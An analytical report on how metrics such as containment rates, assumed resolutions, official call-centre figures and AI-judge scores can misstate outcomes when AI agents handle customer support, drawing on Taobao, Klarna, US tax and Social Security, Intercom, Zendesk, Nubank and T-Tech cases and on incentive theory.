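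This is one person's recollection of events more than fifteen years earlier. If it is accurate, Citibank noticed the gap but closed it only for its most valuable customers. The remedy would also have improved the bank's retention figures for them, so the bank could not have used those figures to tell how other callers fared.

### How fast a randomised comparison works

The Taobao experiment with the AI agent revealed a problem that no customer or worker is known to have raised publicly. After 17 days, the fall in ratings for chats eligible for the AI was at least 3.3 times its standard error, judging by the significance level that Wang and colleagues report. If uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of days, about six days of data would have been enough to tell the fall from chance. This estimate is rough because the researchers followed the same workers throughout, so each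 worker's daily results are not independent.

A comparison group also helps show whether a score has changed only because different customers are answering the survey. In the Taobao experiment, the share of customers who rated their chats stayed similar for workers with and without AI, so a change in who responded is less likely to explain the overall result.

The experiment couldn't detect an effect on the accuracy of the AI's answers because it didn't measure accuracy. Seventeen days would also have been too short to see whether dissatisfied customers left Taobao.

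Alibaba immediately launched the AI agent for all workers, as it had done earlier in 2024 with its AI assistant for human agents. Ni and colleagues report that the assistant launched for everyone on 20 February, the day after the test. Because everyone then had the new system, Alibaba lost the comparison group in both cases and could no longer use it to detect effects that appeared after several months.

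Both papers are dated 2026, which is when the public could learn of the results. Alibaba may have known much sooner, since one of its employees co-wrote the AI agent study. It may have seen ratings fall and decided that faster chats and better service for other customers were worth the drop.

### Official figures and all calls at the US tax agency

Outside auditors can check a contact centre's figures against its own records, but companies rarely publish such audits, so US government agencies provide better public evidence. Unlike companies, these agencies don't lose customers when callers give up, since a taxpayer can't choose another tax agency. But their phone lines combine automated answers, queues and human agents much as companies' phone lines do.

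| Agency and period | Official figure | Broader figure |
|---|---|---|
| Internal Revenue Service, 2025 filing season | 87% "Level of Service" | A person answered 25% of all calls |
| Internal Revenue Service, 2026 filing season | 73% "Level of Service" | A person answered 21% of all calls |
| Social Security, fiscal year 2025 | 15-minute average speed of answer | About 93 minutes before speaking to an employee, including the wait for callbacks |
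| Social Security, fiscal year 2025 | 68 million callers served | Employees handled 33 million of 94 million calls |

The National Taxpayer Advocate leads an independent office within the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency. By law, the office must send its reports to Congress without prior review by the head of the IRS. In June 2026, Advocate Erin Collins reported that the IRS received 48.1 million calls during the 2026 filing season and that its staff answered 9.9 million of them (National Taxpayer Advocate, 2026).

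The IRS's official Level of Service of 73% covers only the "Accounts Management" lines. It excludes calls that the IRS routes to automated answers and callers who hang up before joining a queue. Even on the main lines in this group, staff answered only 59% of calls, according to Newsday.

The 21% figure has the opposite weakness, because it treats every call that staff didn't answer as if the caller got no service. The ten busiest lines received about 16.7 million calls, and staff answered 48% of them. The 31.4 million calls outside those ten lines would fill more than fifty others, even if each were as busy as the tenth. Many of these calls therefore probably ended in the automated system, where some callers may have got what they needed, such as the status of a refund.

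Neither percentage measures how many problems the IRS solved, but the figures for individual lines show which callers had the most trouble reaching anyone. The Level of Service excludes the line for people whose refunds the IRS had frozen because of suspected identity theft, where staff answered 19% of 2.4 million calls. If every call had the same chance of being answered and nobody gave up, a caller would have needed five attempts on average. The Level of Service also excludes the line for people who could not pay their full tax bill, where staff answered 31% of calls, after an average wait of 45 minutes.

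The broader figures also differ somewhat between sources. Current Federal Tax Developments' *Taxpayer Advocate Releases Fiscal Year 2026 Objectives Report to Congress* gives 32% as the share of calls that employees answered in 2025, while the Advocate's 2026 release gives 25% for that year's filing season. The two figures may cover different periods or sets of calls, but both are far below the official 87%.

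Service can also improve while the official figure falls. The IRS employees who answer the Accounts Management lines also handle letters, but the agency can't move them quickly between the two tasks. In January, the National Taxpayer Advocate (2026) reported that these employees had spent up to 34% of their time during filing seasons waiting for calls. In 2023 they waited nearly 1.3 million hours while letters piled up. The IRS later accepted a lower Level of Service so that employees could work on the letters, and the Advocate says many taxpayers benefited. She has recommended that the agency stop using the measure as a benchmark.

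### Social Security's phone figures and bots

The Social Security Administration, which pays pensions and disability benefits, runs a national phone line with automated services and a chatbot that answers 74 common questions. In July 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked its inspector general to examine the agency's waiting times. The audit took five months, much longer than the union needed to challenge Commonwealth Bank, but the auditors had the agency's phone data and could use it to recalculate the agency's figures.

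The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025) concluded that the published figures were accurate and that service had improved. However, the average wait looked short because of how the agency defined waiting. Callers facing a wait of more than five minutes can ask for a callback, and if they accept the first offer, the agency counts their wait as zero. In the fiscal year ending September 2025, employees handled 9.3 million calls from people who stayed on hold and 23.8 million through callbacks.

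The official average speed of answer was 15 minutes, while the average wait for a callback was 108.6 minutes. Callbacks made up 72% of the calls that employees handled, so adding this wait gives a rough average of

15 + 0.72 × 108.6 = 93 minutes.

Waiting for a callback is much less unpleasant than waiting on hold for the same time, so the 93-minute average overstates the burden on callers. But callers can't use the official figure to estimate how soon they are likely to speak to a person. The agency also cancelled any callbacks it had not made by the end of the day, and neither average includes the people whose callbacks were cancelled.

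About 25 million calls ended without service because callers hung up, missed their callbacks, never received them or found all the lines busy. The agency counts a caller as served if automation handled the call, which happened 35 million times. This resembles a containment rate, although since May 2025 the agency has separately counted callers who left the automated system without completing anything. Before then, it counted each automated response instead of each call, so a person who asked two questions could be counted twice.

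The agency's survey results exclude many of these callers. The agency offers its post-call survey only to people who have spoken to an employee, and 87% of those who answered said their issue was resolved on first contact. Callers who dealt only with the automated system made up about half of everyone the agency counted as served. They can leave feedback on the agency's website, but an error by the bot would not directly affect the 87%.

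It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from automation. Average speed of answer fell from 29.7 minutes in January 2025 to 13.3 in June, even though fewer employees were available for the phone line, which suggests that the new system or lower demand helped. In July the agency moved about 1,000 people from local offices to the phones, and the average fell to 7.5 minutes in a month. The auditors did not examine whether service in the local offices suffered.

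Outsiders had trouble following these changes because the agency kept switching which figures it published. In March 2025 it added 13 measures to its website, including the average wait for a callback. In April it kept only three of those 13 and added others. In July it removed everything except average speed of answer, the number of callers served, the calls handled by automation, and how quickly employees answered. Staff told the auditors that these choices reflected the priorities of the agency's leaders, who changed several times that year.

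According to *Social Security Administration Reports Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026* (2026), the average speed of answer fell to 5.6 minutes and automation handled 40% of calls. The inspector general's audit does not cover that year. If the agency still counts callback waits as zero minutes, the 5.6-minute average may again be much shorter than the time callers needed to reach a person.

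## What incentives delayed recognition, and is the gap always a mistake?

No public record from these cases shows that someone kept quiet about bad service because of an incentive. The incentives are easier to document, but their effect on the delays is mostly an inference. Not every gap between metrics and outcomes is a mistake. A company can profit when customers give up on a refund, and two marketing researchers have described call centres whose rules lead customers to give up. Nobody has measured how common such rules are.

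### Incentives inside the company

| Incentive | Does it exist? | Did it delay recognition? |
|---|---|---|
| Savings count at once, lost customers much later | Shown at Klarna | Inferred |
| Public claims make a correction costly | Shown at Klarna | Inferred, with some evidence against |
| Managers benefit from cutting costs or staff | Partly shown at Klarna | Inferred |
| The people who introduce a system also judge it | Described for companies in general | Inferred |
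| Outsourced agents can't press for changes | Partly shown | Inferred |

Klarna based its $40 million estimate on its budget for outside support firms, so it could publish the figure after a month without knowing how customers had fared. Lost customers would have shown up later in the sales figures, with nothing linking them to a chat. Business cases for support software can also count savings without showing how customers fared. In a study of Zendesk's software, Forrester values a 25% fall in customers' contact rate at $10.3 million over three years for a model company. Forrester attributes the fall to better help pages and products, which would be good for customers. But the rate also falls, with the same savings, when customers give up on getting help.

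An executive who corrects a public claim has to admit the mistake to investors as well as to colleagues. Kerr (1995), in *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, an update of a 1975 article, describes a common management folly in which companies hope that employees will raise bad news early but often reward them for reporting good news, true or not. Klarna had told investors that AI was cutting its costs, but its chief executive later conceded that quality had suffered. He did so while the company's share sale was on hold, when the admission could have been especially expensive. The incentive may still have affected his timing or wording.

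His remark that cost had been too dominant a factor is also the best evidence about how Klarna judged its support managers, though it doesn't show that anyone's bonus depended on reducing staff. Managers at Commonwealth Bank tied 45 job cuts to a bot that had been running for two months at most, which suggests they were in a hurry to show savings, but they may have misjudged demand. Managers can also have the opposite incentive. According to Kerr's list, companies that hope for smaller departments often reward managers for adding staff and budget.

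Kerr also explains why companies rarely evaluate their own programmes. The people who would normally evaluate a programme are often the ones who persuaded top management to pay for it, and afterwards they prefer to collect success stories. Outside consultants collect success stories too, for their next client. A support team that chose a bot and also runs its dashboard is in a similar position.

Outsourced agents usually have less influence than Commonwealth Bank's unionised staff. They also have less reason to speak up if they are paid per chat, as Taobao's gig workers were. An agent at an outside firm who notices a bot giving wrong answers may have to convince a supervisor, who then has to raise it with the client. If the firm charges the client per contact, it also earns more when customers come back. None of the available accounts describes an outsourced agent whose warning went unheard,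 so this part is an inference.

### Why a bonus for speed can reduce the value of the work

One of Kerr's examples is an insurance company that measured how accurately its staff paid surgical claims by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Underpaid customers complained, but overpaid customers often kept quiet. Staff also had to pay a certain share of claims within two days, which left little time to ask doctors for clarification. New employees soon learned an informal rule: "When in doubt, pay it out!" Customers who give up on a bot are just as silent as the overpaid customers, but they have lost something rather than gained.

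In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) worked out when a company should avoid such rewards. In their model, a worker divides effort among several tasks, some of which the employer can measure better than others.

Here is a small version with invented numbers. A support agent puts effort *t₁* into closing chats, which the company measures, and effort *t₂* into checking that answers are right, which it doesn't. The personal cost of this effort to the agent is

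C = ½t₁² + ½t₂² + ½t₁t₂ − 6t₁ − 6t₂.

The squared terms mean that each task becomes more tiring the more of it the agent does. The term ½t₁t₂ makes the tasks compete, since effort on one makes the other more tiring too. The last two terms represent the satisfaction of doing the job, which is why the agent does some of both without a bonus. If the company pays a bonus of *a* per unit of *t₁*, the agent chooses the efforts that maximise at₁ − C. This gives two equations:

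t₁ + ½t₂ = 6 + a

½t₁ + t₂ = 6

Suppose that each unit of closing is worth 1 to the company and each unit of checking is worth 3.

| Bonus (a) | Effort on closing chats | Effort on checking answers | Value to the company, before wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 6 | 3 | 15 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 14 |
| 6 | 12 | 0 | 12 |

With the largest bonus, the metric triples while the value of the work falls by a quarter. The agent works harder in total and isn't dishonest.

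If the agent doesn't mind risk, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best bonus is

a = B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂.

B₁ is the value of one more unit of closing, and B₂ is the value of one more unit of checking. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂, taken from the second derivatives of the cost, is the amount of checking that each extra unit of closing displaces, which here is one half. With B₁ = 1 and B₂ = 3, the best bonus is 1 − 3 × ½ = −½, so any positive bonus does harm. If B₂ were only 1, the best bonus would be ½.

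The formula also shows that a bonus is safe when the tasks help each other, because C₁₂ is then negative and the best bonus is larger. For example, an agent who learns the refund rules to answer faster may also answer more accurately. At the opposite extreme, the agent has a fixed amount of attention and doesn't care which task gets it. Any bonus then moves all of it to the measured task, so if the neglected task is essential, the company does best to pay a fixed wage.

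Holmstrom and Milgrom use this result to explain why home renovation contracts rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common. A homeowner can't easily specify or check the quality of the work, so a rushed builder could cut corners. Commercial buyers can set and monitor quality standards, and their contracts often reward punctuality. Similarly, a bonus for speed in a support department is more dangerous if nobody checks the answers.

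A bot's developers have limited hours, which they can spend on raising containment or on testing whether the bot's answers are true. Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend giving the easily measured tasks to one person and the others to someone else. For a bot, this would mean making different people responsible for raising containment and for checking answers.

The model also applies to outsourcing. Holmstrom and Milgrom give customers' goodwill as an example of an asset that is impossible to measure. In their model, an employee with no share in that asset should have weak bonuses, because strong ones would encourage neglect of it, while an independent contractor who owns the asset can have strong ones. A support firm paid per contact and an AI vendor paid per solved problem both have strong incentives to do the work they are paid for, but the goodwill belongs to their clients.

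Customer surveys don't necessarily fix this. Syracuse University's *Learning from Service Experience Ratings* (2026) examines how surveys change employees' behaviour and whether some businesses would be better off not surveying customers at all. In the example above, an agent with a bonus for high ratings might spend more time being friendly, which customers notice immediately, and less time checking facts, which they can't judge until later.

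### When managers mistake the measure for the goal

The agent in the model knows that closing chats isn't the same as helping customers. Managers sometimes lose sight of the difference and act as if the measure were the thing it stands for. Accounting researchers call this surrogation. *Lost in Translation* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2012) found in two experiments that it was most common when managers' pay depended on a single measure of a strategic goal, and less common when it depended on several. *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (2013), by the same researchers, found that managers were less prone to it if they had helped choose the strategy.

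People can start treating a measure as the goal even without a financial incentive. In the experiment described in *Surrogation*, the presence of a measure was enough, apparently because thinking about the measure takes less mental effort than keeping the real goal in mind. *An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives* reports that brain regions that were more active for concrete words than for abstract ones were also more active for phrases about measures than for phrases about strategy. This is consistent with measures being easier to grasp, but it doesn't show that anyone made a worse decision.

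If surrogation delays recognition, removing a bonus won't be enough to fix the problem, because the manager sincerely believes that a high containment rate means good service. Commonwealth Bank's assessment could be an example of surrogation, but the bank hasn't explained how its managers reasoned.

A business article carried by the NZ Herald recommends using several metrics, so that employees remember that none captures the whole strategy. This works only if the metrics fail in different ways. When a customer gives up on a bot, containment, assumed resolutions and cost per contact can all improve, so a manager tracking all three would be no better informed than one tracking any of them alone. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Don’t Let Metrics Critics Undermine Your Business* defends measurement against what it calls an intellectual backlash, arguing that the best strategies increasingly have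 the best metrics. Even Jerry Muller, the historian it criticises, objects to excessive and inappropriate measurement, not to measurement itself.

### What do AI vendors charge for?

Some vendors charge for each problem their software solves, so clients' bills depend on what counts as solved. Intercom charges $0.99 for each resolution by its AI agent, Fin. Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, Intercom's billing guide, counts a conversation as resolved if the customer either confirms that Fin's last answer was satisfactory or leaves without asking for more help. The second case is called an assumed resolution. According to the guide, Intercom charges even when a frustrated customer leaves after an answer, unless Fin has detected the frustration and transferred the customer.

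Intercom also doesn't charge if Fin asks a clarifying question and the customer never replies. It cancels a charge if the customer returns to the same conversation for more help, even in another billing period. The guide doesn't mention canceling the charge if the customer phones instead.

Intercom promises not to charge when a customer explicitly asks for a person, but the same guide includes an exception. Clients can have Fin collect information from customers before transferring them. If a customer asks for a person and then stops replying when Fin asks for details, Intercom still counts the conversation as resolved and charges the client for it.

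Intercom can charge a client even when Fin, its AI agent, transfers the customer to a human. Since late 2025, it has charged for "outcomes", which include cases where Fin completes a procedure that the client designed to end in a transfer. Intercom argues that this can be the right outcome for the client's business, and that clients still pay only for the value Fin delivers. Its head of pricing, Aisling O'Reilly, similarly argued in Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin* that an AI agent's value comes from "the outcome, not the activity". Intercom advises clients to set rules that transfer frustrated customers sooner.

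Zendesk has a stricter rule, introduced in May 2026. It waits until a customer has been silent for 72 hours, then uses a language model to assess from the conversation whether the request was satisfactorily resolved. Zendesk charges for conversations that pass, which it calls "verified resolutions", but not for the rest, which it calls "contained resolutions".

This check should catch many customers who gave up, but it covers only the text of the conversation. Air Canada's chatbot gave a clear and relevant answer about bereavement fares, so that chat might well have passed. Zendesk also supplies the model that determines when Zendesk gets paid, although clients can see the result and the reason for each conversation.

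Zendesk changed its reported success rate at the same time. Its *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026) explains that the automated resolution rate used to include only verified resolutions and now also includes contained ones. If 1,000 conversations include 400 verified resolutions, 200 contained ones, 300 that went to a person and 100 that were only small talk, the rate is 40% under the old definition and 60% under the new one. The increase comes entirely from the 200 conversations that failed the verification check, and no more customers have received help.

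Zendesk warned clients that the rate might rise, and its dashboard shows the two groups separately. Zendesk also recalculated up to two years of past data, so the dashboard should show no sudden jump. But a manager who compares the new rate with one from an old presentation would see an improvement that never happened. Zendesk says that the change shows more accurately how much work the AI handles, and that clients had been unsure which conversations they were paying for.

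Sierra, another vendor, charges only for outcomes that customers confirm, according to My AskAI's *What is Outcome-Based Pricing?* My AskAI competes with Sierra, so its description is weaker evidence than Sierra's own terms would be.

The next table compares charging per conversation with two ways of charging per resolution. At first, a bot has 1,000 conversations a month. In 500 it solves the customer's problem, in 200 the customer gives up silently after an answer, and in 300 the customer goes to a person. Half of the customers with solved problems confirm that the bot solved them.

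| Vendor's monthly income (invented numbers) | $0.70 per conversation | $0.99 per resolution, silence counts | $0.99 per confirmed resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | $700 | $693 | $248 |
| The bot solves 100 of the problems that went to people | $700 | $792 | $297 |
| Instead, 100 of those customers give up silently | $700 | $792 | $248 |

A vendor that charges per conversation earns nothing extra for solving more problems, and it earns more if customers have to start a new conversation. Charging per resolution rewards improvement, but if a customer who stops replying counts as resolved, the vendor earns just as much by driving customers away. Charging only for confirmed resolutions avoids this, but it leaves the vendor unpaid for many customers it helped, so the vendor would presumably charge more for each confirmed resolution. None of this shows that a vendor has deliberately made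 customers give up, and a vendor whose bot did so might lose the client.

Clients can act as a check on inflated resolution counts because they pay for false resolutions. In May 2024, a user with 14 support agents complained in Zendesk's *We are excited to launch AI agents and automated resolutions!*, a discussion thread about an earlier version of its pricing. The user's bot had recorded about 1,300 automated resolutions in 30 days, many of them false, against a monthly allowance of 210. The user expected to pay over $10,000 more a year and wanted Zendesk to count a resolution only when a customer clicked to confirm it.

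A manager who reports the automation rate to the board has the opposite interest, since a loose definition makes the rate look better. When the same definition determined both the bill and the success rate, a client had to pay for every false success it reported. Under Zendesk's new rules, contained resolutions raise the success rate without adding to the bill, so nobody at the client has a financial reason to dispute them. Forrester's *Zendesk Relate 2026 Showed Why Agentic Customer Service Starts With Knowledge* views charging for verified resolutions favourably because it aligns the vendor's interests with its clients'. That is a fair description of the bill, but it doesn't apply to the success rate, which also counts contained resolutions.

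### Can a company profit when customers give up?

The incentives described so far explain how a company could fail to notice bad service. Kerr also mentions hypocrisy as a reason odd reward systems survive, because the people who set the rewards may be getting what they want. In *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, Boettger and Greer (1994) replied that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals, so a reward that looks foolish can be sensible. A company that talks about excellent service but rewards low costs might be hypocritical, or it might be trying to serve both goals.

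*Why Customer Service Frustrates Consumers* (Dukes and Zhu, 2019) presents a mathematical model of a company that handles complaints in tiers. First-level agents can offer only limited compensation, and customers who want more must spend extra time and effort, called a hassle cost, to reach a manager. People with smaller losses decide this isn't worth it, and the hassle may also discourage people with false claims. The main result is that a company can make more profit with tiers than without them.

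In an invented example, 1,000 customers have valid complaints, of whom 600 have lost $30 each and 400 have lost $100 each. First-level agents can offer $10, while managers pay the full loss, but reaching a manager takes time and effort worth $25 to each customer. Customers who lost $30 could gain only another $20 from a manager, so they take the $10 and stop, while those who lost $100 continue.

| | Any agent can pay in full | Tiered service |
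|---|---|---|
| Paid to customers who lost $30 | $18,000 | $6,000 |
| Paid to customers who lost $100 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Customers' hassle costs | $0 | $10,000 |

The company saves $12,000, while its customers lose $22,000 in compensation and effort. If the first level is a bot, the company can report the 60% of contacts that end there as a 60% containment rate. The metric and the profit both improve because those contacts go no further.

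The result assumes, among other things, that escalating is unpleasant enough to deter people. *Exploiting Hassle Costs by Tiered Customer Complaint Management* (Dukes, 2016), an early summary of the work, states that tiers are profitable only if hassle costs are sufficiently high. In this version, the company still honours legitimate complaints from customers who persist, and it gives first-level agents more authority for more expensive products.

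People with higher hassle costs receive less. In the example, someone who can't phone during working hours and faces a $100 cost to escalate, instead of $25, would give up on a $100 loss as well. In *Why Bad Customer Service Is Probably Here to Stay* (2019), Dukes and Zhu note that older people generally find online complaint processes harder, and that African American and Latino customers are less inclined to complain than college-educated white customers. They infer that tiers probably disadvantage these groups more, but they didn't measure the payouts.

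The evidence that real companies work this way comes mainly from interviews. Dukes and Zhu's *Why is customer service so bad?* (2019) reports on customer service at over a dozen companies in finance, technology and travel, most of which had at least two levels of agents. One call centre in India, which served a company that sold language courses, forbade its first-level agents to give refunds. They could only replace items or report on an order. Customers who insisted on a refund had to phone the company's US headquarters during business hours.

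That rule made refunds harder to get, but it may have had another purpose. Dukes and Zhu acknowledge that hassle can screen out fraud, since someone lying about a faulty laptop has little to gain if they have to bring it to the shop. Companies might also restrict refunds because first-level agents are inexperienced. Zhu told the Star Tribune that the researchers had relied on anecdotes and published reports and had not measured service across industries. Their work therefore shows that friction can be profitable and that some companies have rules that create it, but not how many companies created those rules to increase profit.

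Dukes and Zhu noted in 2019 that chatbots were taking over the first level of customer service. They described systems that monitored the tone and pace of callers' voices and transferred those who sounded angry enough to leave the company. Taobao's AI agent also transferred customers when a program detected frustration, and Intercom recommends something similar. Such a rule can help a customer get past a failing bot, but people who stay polite get less help. The Taobao customer who was 55 yuan short got the money only because they kept asking after the AI had found nothing wrong.

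Fortune (2024) takes a position between the two explanations. Companies save money when customers first reach an agent who can't give refunds, because many give up before reaching someone who can. But many companies are aiming for cheap service, and bad service is a consequence. Fortune also notes that automated phone lines work smoothly for roughly a third of complaints, those that need only a few button presses. The writer Cory Doctorow goes much further in *Californians have the legal right to bypass customer service chatbots* (2026), arguing that most large companies use customer service to wear their customers down, and that this saves money only if they have "hostages, not customers". He offers this as an opinion, without data, but his condition that customers can't easily switch to a competitor matches the researchers' prediction.

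### Does competition prevent it?

Dukes and Zhu expect tiers to be more common in markets with little competition, which would explain why Americans complain so much about airlines, cable companies and internet providers. In the example above, the company saves $12,000 on 1,000 complaints. Losing 60 more customers would cancel that saving if each is worth $200 in future profit, as would losing 12 if each is worth $1,000. Where customers have no alternative, almost none will leave, so the company keeps nearly all of the saving.

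Zhu told the University of Minnesota that companies that depend on long-term customers tend to have fewer tiers and give compensation more readily, but probably charge higher prices to pay for it. But Dukes's early summary also links higher hassle costs to higher prices, so customers can't tell from a high price which kind of complaint department they will meet.

Competition among a few companies may not be enough to prevent poor service. *Product Returns and the Value of Search Prominence* (2024) models two companies that accept returns, one of which consumers look at first. If returning a product is already a little troublesome, making it slightly more so raises both companies' prices and the first company's profit, while consumers lose. The hassle makes people less willing to try the second company's product, so both can charge more. The model is about returned goods, not complaints, and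 the result covers only small hassles. An article in Financial History (2024) that quotes Dukes describes a similar danger in markets with a few large companies. If one moves its phone service to chatbots to save on wages, the others have a reason to follow, and customers unhappy with one company's bot would then find another bot at its competitor.

Many marketing studies, however, link satisfaction with repeat purchases, retention, recommendations and profits. If bad service usually drives customers away, providing it on purpose would be a poor strategy for most companies. But much of this evidence is correlational, and profitable companies can also afford better service. Some unhappy customers may also stay because switching is too much trouble, as the bank study by Buell and colleagues suggested.

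Dukes and Zhu point to United Airlines, which remained highly profitable and lost no noticeable market share after a passenger was violently removed from a flight in 2017. This is weak evidence about complaint handling, because the incident involved one flight and passengers on many routes had few other airlines to choose from. It does show that a company can get very bad publicity without losing many customers.

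Both findings can be true of the same company. A bank that spares only its most valuable customers the phone menu, as Citibank reportedly did, protects their loyalty and still saves money on everyone else.

The people who choose a support system may not be the ones who use it. BlackBeltHelp, the university support provider, told Dada and colleagues that at least one client had bought only the chatbot, without BlackBeltHelp's live agents. Students are unlikely to change university because of a bad help desk, so the client risks little. It may also have had no budget for anything else.

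### How to tell design from error

A company can cause the same harm by mistake, accept it to save money, or intend it. The metrics look alike in all three cases, so telling them apart requires other evidence.

| Evidence | Mistake | Accepted trade-off | Design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal records before launch | Nobody examined the harm | Tests found harm, and managers judged the savings worth it | The business case counts abandoned claims as a benefit |
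| Wrong answers | Some favour customers, others the company | Much the same | Most discourage valid claims |
| Access to a person | Equally hard for sales and refunds | Limited wherever it is expensive | Easy for sales, hard for refunds |
| After the company learns of the harm | It fixes the problem | It keeps the system and may limit the damage | It keeps the barrier or adds another |

Air Canada's chatbot looks like a mistake on this test, because it promised customers a refund that the airline's policy excluded, and a bot designed to save on refunds would have done the opposite. The airline later deliberately refused to pay, but it was applying an existing rule. Commonwealth Bank's staffing assessment also looks like a mistake, since the bank withdrew it within weeks.

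Klarna's emphasis on cost is closer to an accepted trade-off than to a mistake, at least as its chief executive described it. Alibaba's immediate launch of its AI agent may also have been an accepted trade-off, if its managers had already seen the lower ratings.

To measure how much friction matters, a company could send a random group of complaining customers directly to an agent who can give refunds, and keep its usual process for the rest. If the first group receives more compensation, the company could examine the additional claims. If most are valid, the usual process has been keeping money from people who were entitled to it, and if most are false, it has mainly been preventing fraud.

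Such a test would measure the effect of the friction, but not why the company created it. To establish the reason, an investigator would need the original business case, any tests of how friction changed refunds, and the instructions that limited what first-level agents could pay. A document that listed "fewer customers will pursue claims" as an expected benefit would be much stronger evidence of intent than any satisfaction score.

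## Which measurements follow customer outcomes more closely?

Checking whether the answers were right and what customers do in the following days tracks outcomes more closely than containment or a survey taken right after the chat. These checks cost more, and companies can distort them too. Nubank and T-Tech, which run their own AI support agents, described such checks in detail in 2026.

### Nubank's five agents

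Gupta and colleagues tested five AI agents on Nubank's customers, each against an earlier system. They measured tNPS and the self-service rate.

| Agent | Change in tNPS (points) | Change in self-service rate (points) | tNPS compared with human experts (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt management | +40 | +2.9 | −23.6 |
| Card management | +38.3 | +4.8 | −1.1 |
| Card delivery | +37 | +29 | −10 |
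| Product explanations | +12.3 | −1.5 | −6.2 |
| Credit limits | +4.5 | +7.5 | −7.1 |

The gains depend heavily on how poor the earlier systems were. The card-delivery agent gained 37 points and was still 10 below the human experts, so its predecessor must have been about 47 points below them. That predecessor could only search help articles or transfer the customer. The earlier debt agent was about 64 points behind the experts. For credit limits, the earlier gap was only about 12 points, which left much less room for improvement.

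Four of the five agents improved on both measures, so they can't have raised satisfaction just by transferring more customers to people. But the kind of customer they transferred may have changed. The engineers taught the card-delivery agent to detect frustration and escalate early, and to reissue cards without human help. Reissuing cards could have raised the self-service rate, while escalating early could have removed the unhappiest customers from the AI's survey.

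The comparison with human experts has a similar problem, because the experts receive the cases the AI couldn't handle. The AI might be further behind on identical cases. The study also gives no confidence intervals or survey response rates for these results.

Before each launch, AI judges graded the new version's conversations. Among the ten card-delivery versions, those that failed fewer of these checks got higher tNPS, so the team could drop weak versions early. However, later versions generally had more tools, which could have improved both figures. The researchers also compared the grades with a survey, not with whether the cards arrived.

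### How well do AI judges agree with people?

An AI judge is a language model that grades a conversation against written criteria. Nubank had five for card delivery, covering, for example, whether the agent was concise and whether it fully resolved the request. Nubank's analysts explained each label they gave, and a program called GEPA repeatedly rewrote the judge's instructions, using these explanations to correct its mistakes.

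The simplest test of a judge is how often it gives the same answer as a person, but that can be misleading when most chats go well. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance. Suppose an analyst and an AI judge read the same 100 chats and decide whether each problem was solved:

| Invented numbers | Analyst: solved | Analyst: not solved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: solved | 75 | 10 | 85 |
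| Judge: not solved | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

They agree on 85 chats, so the observed agreement, *pₒ*, is 0.85. If the judge had handed out its 85 "solved" labels at random, the expected agreement would be

pₑ = 0.85 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.71.

Kappa is the share of the possible improvement over chance that the judge achieves:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) = (0.85 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71) = 0.48.

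A judge that marked every chat as solved would agree with the analyst 80% of the time and have a kappa of 0. But kappa gives both kinds of error the same weight, so the table itself is also worth checking. This judge missed half of the 20 failures, which matters more to customers than its five false alarms.

Nubank's results show why small test sets are a problem. After GEPA had improved it, the judge that graded how the agent verified customers' input was right in 88.9% of test cases, compared with 77.8% for always choosing the more common label. The test set contained only about 27 conversations, so the difference was three conversations. The judge for the delivery-data check improved from 58% to 73%, so it was still wrong in more than a quarter of cases. The study reports no accuracy for the judge of complete resolution, which is the closest to the customer outcome.

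Gupta and colleagues used kappa to compare AI models with each other, not with the analysts. On one question, two OpenAI models, GPT-5 and o3, had a kappa of 0.95. This suggests that the instructions were clear, but two models can also make the same mistake. On the same question, the model Nubank used as its judge matched the analysts' label 82% of the time. The analysts' labels were split almost evenly. If the judge's were too, its kappa with the analysts was only about 0.64.

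T-Tech compared its judge with human assessors on 1,025 answers by its support agents, and *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* reports a kappa of 0.38. The researchers reviewed all 291 disagreements. The judge had missed 103 real errors, and the assessors had missed 40 omissions that the judge caught. In another 70 cases, the assessors had flagged currency symbols that their labelling software had corrupted.

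Correcting those 110 human labels raised kappa to 0.62. That figure is probably too high because the researchers concentrated on disagreements, and correcting only those can hardly lower kappa. The review still shows that a company needs to check its human assessors as well as its AI judge.

### A practical set of measures

The following measures miss different problems, so a company that uses all of them is harder to mislead than one that relies on a single measure.

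| Measure | Failure it catches | How a company can game it |
|---|---|---|
| A random group of customers served by people from the start | The AI looks good only because it gets easy cases | Understaff the human group, or end the test early |
| Repeat contacts across all channels | Unsolved problems come back by phone or email | Use a short window, define "same problem" narrowly, or make the company harder to reach |
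| Satisfaction with the whole journey | The AI protects its own score by passing on hard cases | Send the survey before the promised refund is due |
| Expert audits of chats that ended in silence | Customers gave up or believed a wrong answer | Show the experts only the transcript, or prompt customers to say "thanks" so that fewer chats count as silent |
| Results by type of problem | Service got much worse for a small group | Redraw the categories after seeing the results |

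The randomised comparison works only if the company counts each customer in the group it first assigned them to, even if the AI later transfers them to a person. The company should also publish each group's results, not just the difference between them. Otherwise a report that the AI is "on par" could hide a decline in human service, as may have happened at Klarna.

These tests need many customers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in repeat contacts from 40% to 42%, a company needs roughly

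16 × 0.4 × 0.6 / 0.02² = 9,600

customers in each group. A large bank could reach that number in days, but a small shop might need years and would learn more from reading individual cases.

The measured difference in repeat contacts can depend on the time window. In T-Tech's randomised test, the new agent's repeat contact rate was 3.7 points lower than the old bot's within 24 hours, 5.2 points lower within 48 hours and 2.9 points lower within five days. Some customers apparently came back later instead of not coming back at all. Reporting only the 48-hour figure would have made the new agent look best.

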